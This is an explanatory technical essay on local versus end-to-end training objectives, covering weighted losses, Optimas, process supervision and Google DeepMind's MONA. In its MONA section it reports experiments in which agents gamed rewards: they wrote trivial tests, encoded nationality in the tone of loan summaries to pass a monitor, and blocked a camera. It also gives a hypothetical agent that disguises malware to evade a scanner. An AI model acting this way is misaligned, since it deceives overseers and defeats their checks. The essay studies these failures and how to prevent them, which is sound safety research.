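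They compared it with adjusting the predictions afterwards. A model trained without weights estimates the plain probability $q$ of pneumonia. The prediction that minimises the weighted loss is then

$$p=\frac{99\,q}{99\,q+(1-q)}$$

A probability of 1% becomes 50%, 10% becomes about 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. If both models had learned everything there was to learn, they would have made the same predictions, but in practice they did not.

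The main experiments used a standard neural network for chest X-rays. A second application used a transformer to classify everyday photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections, with the extra weight on the hardest class to recognise. Autor and colleagues trained each model five times. Classification utility, in the last column, measures the benefit of the system's final choice of class for each image, under the same weights.

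| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
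| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in every row. For pneumonia, it was better in all five runs and after every pass through the data, so stopping training at a different point would not have changed the result. The effect on decisions was much smaller. On the photographs, where the loss fell most, the final classifications hardly improved.

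Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of the loss, which determines both what the model should predict, given what it has learned, and how much it gains by learning more. The weights have the right influence on the prediction. But once they push almost every prediction close to 100%, further evidence barely changes the output, so gradient descent can reduce the loss only slightly by finding it. In the extreme case where only pneumonia has any weight, the best strategy is to predict pneumonia for everyone without looking at the X-ray.

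Suppose 1% of patients have pneumonia, and the weighted and unweighted losses are scaled to be equal for a model that ignores the X-rays. If a model then learns to split a group of patients with a 30% risk into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 50%, the weighted loss falls only about 15% as much as the unweighted loss does.

In theory, however, weighting can also strengthen the incentive to learn, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge for extreme probabilities. If the model instead splits a group with a 1% risk into groups with risks of 0% and 2%, the weighted loss rewards it about 2.5 times as much. This is the distinction that matters for the decision, because with costs of 99 to 1 a doctor should act on any risk above 1%. Weighting may still have done worse in the experiments because a network learns to recognise faint signs of pneumonia partly by learning to grade the obvious ones.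 The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against weighting than the theory is.

Human costs still have to be accounted for, either in training or by adjusting predictions afterward, since unweighted models whose predictions nobody adjusted did significantly worse than weighted ones. The finding agrees with the earlier argument for proper losses, that a forecaster can supply honest probabilities and leave the costs to whoever makes the decision. It also fits the research on routes and squared loss, since a large network is flexible enough to gain little from a loss that emphasizes particular errors. The evidence comes from classification with a few fixed weightings, and Autor and colleagues published it as a working paper, without peer review. It does not cover decisions that depend on many predictions at once, such as choosing a route.

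### Joint training and its costs

If every part of a system is differentiable, developers can skip the local losses and train all the parts on the final one. For an upstream component $v$ with parameters $\theta_v$ and a downstream component $w$, the gradient of the system's loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_v}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_w}\cdot\frac{\partial f_w}{\partial f_v}\cdot\frac{\partial f_v}{\partial\theta_v}$$

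The middle factor measures how the output of $v$ affects the output of $w$, an effect that a local loss leaves out. The decision-focused system for ARMMAN's calls works this way, with the planner as $w$.

Joint, or end-to-end, training can need far more data than training meaningful components separately. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua compared the two approaches for systems that need extremely high accuracy, such as driverless cars. They demonstrated cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples.

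An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose a system sees ten pictures and has to say whether an odd number of them contain a pedestrian. Early in training, its detector is right about each picture 60% of the time. The final answer is then right with a probability of only

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(0.2)^{10}\approx 50.000005\%$$

Improving the detector slightly barely changes this figure, so the final label provides almost no training signal. Labels for the individual pictures would immediately show which changes to the detector help. Real driving is a less extreme case, and its end-to-end labels are easy to collect because every recorded trip shows what a human driver did, whereas someone has to draw the boxes around pedestrians by hand.

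Training components on the system's objective also makes faults harder to diagnose. If a forecaster is trained only to improve a planner's choices, its output no longer has to be a travel time in minutes, so engineers cannot check it against measured times. When the system takes a bad route, they cannot easily tell which component was at fault.

A component trained for one partner may also be useless to another. The forecast of 40 and 44 minutes was perfect for choosing between the two original routes. If a third, 30-minute route opens and another forecaster predicts its time correctly, the planner will take it and lose 10 minutes. With the forecast of 21.1 and 20.9 minutes, the planner would still lose only 2 minutes.

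Companies developing automated driving weigh these drawbacks differently. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended using a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. He argued that the boundary between perception and planning is ill-defined, and that gradients passed back from the commands to the sensors optimise the whole network. He accepted that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at the start. Mobileye, which Shashua runs and where Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer, has favoured systems made of distinct components.

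Other companies combine the two approaches. In December 2025, Waymo described a model whose parts exchange learned representations and are trained end to end. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which engineers can use for safety checks. The driver-assistance system that Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz presented in January 2026 runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional safety system. Each company was describing a product it sells, so these statements are better evidence of what developers believe than of which design is safer.

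### Pipelines without gradients

Gradients cannot pass through a search engine, a choice between two commercial models or the wording of a prompt, so developers of language-model pipelines can use prompt optimisers instead. DSPy searches for instructions and worked examples that raise the score of the whole pipeline. TextGrad has a language model criticise the outputs and revises the prompts in response. These tools adjust only some of a system's settings, and testing each combination on the whole pipeline takes a lot of computation.

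Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, propose learning a local objective for each component that agrees with the system's objective. Let $R$ be the score of the final output, and let $r_k(x_k,y_k)$ be the local reward for component $k$ when it receives the input $x_k$ and produces the output $y_k$. The local reward is aligned if, for any two outputs $y^+$ and $y^-$ that the component might produce,

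$$r_k(x_k,y^+)\ge r_k(x_k,y^-)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathbb E[R\mid y^+]\ge\mathbb E[R\mid y^-]$$

The expectation averages over the variable behaviour of the components downstream. Difference rewards satisfy a similar condition, but they require a calculation of what the system would have achieved otherwise. Optimas learns to predict the comparison from examples. It works as follows:

1. The system runs as far as component $k$, which produces two different outputs for the same input.
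2. The downstream components run several times on each output. Optimas averages the final scores and marks the output with the higher average as the better one.
3. A small language model learns to give the better output a higher reward. It minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r_k(x_k,y^+)-r_k(x_k,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The components share this model, but each has its own final layer.
4. Optimas picks a component at random and improves it by its local reward. For a prompt, it ranks candidate wordings. For a trainable model, it uses reinforcement learning. For a setting with a few possible values, such as the choice of model, it samples values with high rewards more often.
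5. The changed component goes back into the system for a small validation test, and Optimas keeps the change only if the final score improves.
6. After each accepted change, Optimas collects a small batch of new comparisons and updates the local rewards. It then returns to step 4.

The last step is necessary because a change to one component can make the other rewards wrong. For example, the retriever's reward may have learned to favour short documents because the old language model handled long ones poorly. If a new model handles them well, that reward has to change even though the retriever has not. Components downstream of a change may also receive inputs unlike those on which their rewards were trained.

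Most of the work happens in step 4, which needs only the local reward and the component itself, so Optimas needs fewer runs of the complete system. In the experiments, it used the equivalent of about 710 full runs per system on average, compared with 790 for DSPy and 800 for TextGrad.

### How well learned local rewards work

The experiments covered five pipelines, each with its own measure of success. The table gives average scores and their reported spread.

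| System | Unoptimised | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.21 ± 3.78 | 20.88 ± 3.53 | 18.18 ± 0.82 | 24.24 ± 0.82 |
| Medical questions | 57.46 ± 0.75 | 56.96 ± 2.24 | 60.26 ± 0.40 | 69.13 ± 0.33 |
| Biomedical search | 40.73 ± 0.64 | 41.31 ± 1.67 | 41.40 ± 0.04 | 50.54 ± 0.70 |
| Questions that need several documents | 33.80 ± 1.51 | 24.86 ± 1.19 | 44.90 ± 0.32 | 50.48 ± 1.48 |
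| Writing and checking code | 36.67 ± 1.35 | 35.71 ± 0.10 | 33.81 ± 2.75 | 38.92 ± 0.36 |

Optimas had the highest score on all five tasks. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best competing method, but this is slightly high because two of the five gains were not calculated against the best alternative. For recommendations, the best alternative was a reinforcement-learning method that scored 21.89. For code, it was the unoptimised system, which beat every competing optimiser. The average gain over the best alternative on each task is about 10.6%.

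DSPy's results show that an optimiser can help one system much more than another. It raised the score on questions that need several documents from 33.80 to 44.90, far more than the spread in scores. On product recommendation the score fell from 21.21 to 18.18, but the unoptimised system's score varied by 3.78, so the drop may be noise. Optimas's gain of 3.03 on the same system may be noise too. The improvements on medical questions and biomedical search are much less likely to be noise.

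On medical questions, the method of Chen and colleagues, which selects a language model for each part of the pipeline, came closest to Optimas. It scored 67.93, 1.2 points below Optimas, but needed many more runs of the system. Choosing the right models therefore accounted for most of the available improvement in that pipeline.

To check whether the local rewards were aligned, the researchers measured how often the rewards were higher for the output that led to the better final result. The average was 77.96%, ranging from about 65% on medical questions to 91% on code. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, scored 49.52%, no better than chance. Chen and colleagues had successfully used a language model as a judge, but they asked it whether a component had done its own job well. Predicting how an output will affect everything downstream is harder and seems to require data from the system itself.

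When the researchers improved a single component, the system's final score generally rose with the accuracy of the reward they used. On the questions that need several documents, an eighth of the training data was enough for 65% accuracy, and backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters all reached 70% to 73%.

The rewards still rank more than one pair in five wrongly, and optimising hard against them would risk the overoptimisation seen with reward models for chatbots. The validation test in step 5 limits this, but it is a weak filter if the validation set is small, because a change that makes no real difference will pass nearly half the time by chance. Over many rounds, some of the apparent progress on the validation set will be luck, so scores on separate test data are more reliable.

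Optimas is also guaranteed only to converge to a component-wise optimum, and only under some technical conditions, including that each component has a single best setting given the others. It can therefore miss an improvement that requires changing two components at once, as the two teams that stayed with format A did. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues note that this is a general limitation of non-convex optimisation.

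All these results come from the developers of Optimas, who designed the five pipelines and ran the competing methods themselves. Optimisers of this kind have many settings, and researchers usually know best how to tune their own. Tests by other groups, on pipelines that companies already use, would better show how much of the advantage remains.

A local reward also inherits any fault in the system's measure of success. In the pipeline for questions that need several documents, the final score measured the answer's word overlap with a reference answer, and so penalised extra words. The local reward for the component that writes the answer learned to score short outputs higher, and the optimised prompt limited their length. This raised the final score but would have made the answers less useful to a user who wanted an explanation.

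## The safety argument for keeping objectives local

Suppose a company trains an agent to use a computer and rewards it only for the profit it makes. The agent might discover that ransomware is profitable. If the company then scans outgoing code and deducts reward for any malware it finds, the agent may learn to compress the malware so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this hypothetical case in *MONA* to argue that training on outcomes can reward behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it.

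Decision-focused training and Optimas tie each component more closely to the final result. Some AI safety researchers instead recommend giving every component an objective that people can judge directly, even if the system then scores worse.

### Supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), which explains the strategy of their research organisation, Ought. They place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimise an outcome-based system end to end and check only the final results. For a process-based system, they divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step. Similarly, astronomers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan, though they had never launched a similar telescope.

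To build a system that answers questions, developers could train one network to write search queries, another to extract relevant passages and a third to summarise them. People would demonstrate or judge each task separately. In the outcome-based version, developers would train all three networks together on the quality of the final answers.

Factored cognition breaks a long task into short subtasks that each make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a system could search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. A person can check whether a study was randomised without knowing whether the supplements eventually helped. The system can also decide how to divide the task, since that is another subtask that people can judge.

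In what Ought calls safety by construction, every component learns only to do its own job well, as judged by someone who understands that job. Training then never rewards any component for manipulating the final measure, so the system as a whole has no incentive to do so either. This doesn't guarantee correct answers. They also require dividing the task well, and few real tasks can be divided without loss.

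Process supervision also has a practical advantage when outcomes arrive too late to train on. For example, experts can judge the reasoning behind a thirty-year forecast of a policy's effects now, without waiting to see whether the forecast was right.

### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) applies a similar idea to AI development as a whole. He argues for picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than as a single mind that pursues goals. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Even superhuman translation would count as a service, although it requires detailed knowledge of the world.

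Drexler divides research the same way. His slides for a 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". AI could therefore speed up its own improvement without any single system having that as its goal. Agents would be one kind of product the services supply.

Developers judge each service by an objective they choose, and they optimise the service for it. Ought places Drexler's picture between supervising process and supervising outcomes, because each service has a clear role but learns from its results. The safety argument depends on each objective being bounded. A translation service that games its quality score may produce bad translations, but its training doesn't reward it for anything that happens after it delivers the text.

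However, bounds on each service do not limit what the services do in combination. Some customers may also want a system with an unbounded goal. An owner who only wants more money, for example, might prefer an agent that pursues profit with little supervision to a set of separate services.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, apply the idea to the successive actions of a single agent. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises its immediate reward plus all expected later rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval, $r^A$:

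$$\text{ordinary: }\ r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb E\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: }\ r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score had a tenth of the weight of the second reward, which was mainly the share of tests that the code passed. Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code passes 70% of the varied tests and all the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 0.79 for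 the varied tests and 1.09 for the trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. At the first step, MONA counts only the weighted correctness score, which is 0.09 for both sets, so trivial tests have no advantage.

In the experiment, after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of good tests. Both agents received the same rewards for each step, so step-level rewards alone did not prevent the cheating. The difference came from whether the second reward could influence the first action.

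In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

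The ordinary agent scored well above this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect it.

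It is less clear that the ordinary agent was evading the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still used tone. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outcome training can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that monitoring caused them.

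In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with MONA avoided this, while agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to cheat. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that had started out always cheating, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

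### The cost in performance

The MONA agent scored lower on loans, as its designers wanted, but on other tasks a lower score could mean a loss of real skill. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

How much performance is lost by keeping objectives local depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the true future value of each action under optimal play. If the approval instead equals the value of letting an expert take over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. When the researchers added random noise to the approval in the grid experiment, the one-step agent failed at the task more often, and agents needed to optimise over more steps to do well.

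Basing approval on what actually happens can bring back hidden signals. In the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as approval. The agent soon learned to pass on nationality through tone again, because the frozen model responded to it. A prediction market could have a similar problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and so give the summary a high price.

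Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for today's systems, where they expect better monitoring to be enough.

### Feedback on steps and on answers

Researchers have tested process supervision mainly on mathematics, because they can check both the final answer and each line of working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained 70-billion-parameter language models on school math problems. Some models learned from worked solutions written by people, and others from their own solutions, filtered by whether the final answer was correct. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the system chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. The last column gives the share of correct answers with at least one faulty step.

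| Training of the solver | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

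The two kinds of training led to similar final answers, but solvers trained on final answers reached them by faulty steps more often. One solution correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days, but claimed that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both human raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

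Surprisingly, the reward model trained on final answers agreed with people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it was easier for the model to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn against expecting the same result in other domains. A wrong step in arithmetic usually makes the final answer wrong, whereas manipulating a user may improve the user's satisfaction rating.

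*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used much more human feedback and harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score a solution. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 recent exam questions, the same method solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

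The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models and identical solutions. Step feedback produced better results at every amount of data. They concluded that this safer method had a "negative alignment tax", meaning it also performed better.

That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among solutions and never trained a solver against them, so the results do not show whether a solver would learn to exploit a reward model that judges steps. The step labels also depended partly on outcomes, because the labellers knew the correct answers and most of the solutions they saw looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer.

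### Reasoning models since 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a prominent reasoning model whose developers rewarded outcomes rather than individual steps. They used fixed rules to reward correct final answers and the required format, because a learned judge becomes easier to exploit as training continues. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers had tried reward models that scored individual steps and abandoned them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected the solver to exploit a learned judge, which they would then have to retrain.

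This training produced strong results, and the model learned to check its own work. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the model's first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. Its training rewarded only final answers, so it did not encourage readable reasoning. The developers addressed this by first training on selected examples of readable reasoning.

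Outcome training has also produced models that judge individual steps well. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check mathematical solutions by writing out its reasoning, using only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. The model scored 77.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps. A version that reasons at greater length scored 85.2, higher than a specialised step judge with 72 billion parameters.

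Many developers now derive step labels from outcomes because human labels are expensive. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several methods that do this by repeated sampling. A system completes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed, the step might score 0.8. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which extracts step rewards from outcome labels during training.

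These methods may improve performance, but they defeat the safety argument. A step that helps deceive the final checker earns a high score because it leads to reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude such feedback from MONA. The same objection applies to the rewards in Optimas, which are local in form but trained to predict the final score.

### Whether people can divide and judge the work

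Some tasks have no obvious steps that people can judge. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where measurements of area and power consumption can guide an optimiser directly, but judging each placement would require detailed expert knowledge. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether the gains from step feedback in mathematics will extend to medicine, law or biology, where errors are less clear-cut.

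One reply is that judging a step is usually easier than thinking of it. MONA's overseer only has to see why an action helps, not know how to complete the task. The steps can also be as large as people can evaluate accurately. But a larger step leaves more room for cheating, and for a very capable system the largest safe step might be too small to be useful.

A commenter on Ought's post suggested that human supervision is scarce and might do more good if people used it to specify the desired outcome better. The argument is strong where a complete and reliable measure exists, as it does for many programming problems. It is weaker for long-range policy, where the outcome is unavailable, or for an agent that can interfere with the measurement.

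The people or models that judge steps can also be wrong, and systems can over-optimise for their judgements, as they can with other reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that badly specified step rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards. Such step rewards can also encourage needlessly long reasoning, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). *VeriGate* (2026) therefore combines a learned judge of steps with a reliable check of the final answer.

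MONA does not remove this problem either, because its agent still has an incentive to make the overseer approve of the current action, for instance by telling a user what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, an agent could also cheat in a single step by hard-coding the expected output of each test.

The safety argument is that local judgement limits what an agent can achieve by cheating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and reward, but not later ones. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence later ones, so it may spend many steps preparing to deceive its judge. The proof concerns what training rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could still pursue long-term schemes for other reasons, such as a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

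### Competition and selection by results

A safer method has little effect if nobody uses it. Ought concedes that computer vision and language processing began with structured systems, which end-to-end training replaced because it worked much better. Almost any process-based system could score better on a chosen measure if its owner trained all the parts together. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded without step judges, which fits this history.

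Ought hopes that process-based systems could protect themselves by having one part of the system reject any proposed change that raised the final score but made a component's role unclear. A commenter replied that the system's owners would be under strong pressure to remove this rule. The commenter found reuse a more promising advantage, since one general vision network can serve many kinds of robot, which spreads its training cost. Laws that require transparency could also help, and so could visible failures of outcome-based systems, if a workable alternative already existed.

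Selection can bring back outcome pressure even if every component has a purely local objective. A company that trains many systems and keeps the one with the best results may pick one that games the final measure, just as a planner with many options tends to pick one whose value it overestimates. Customers who choose between companies by results add another round of selection.

Choosing among a few finished systems optimises for the measure much less strongly than training, which adjusts billions of parameters towards it at every step. Ought considers small amounts of outcome-based optimisation acceptable if most of the system remains process-based. But the selection pressure accumulates if each generation of systems starts from those selected in the last. Developers could use final results only to reject clear failures, and rank the remaining systems by how well people can justify each system's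 steps. This would reduce the pressure without removing it, because it would still favour systems whose failures the tests miss.
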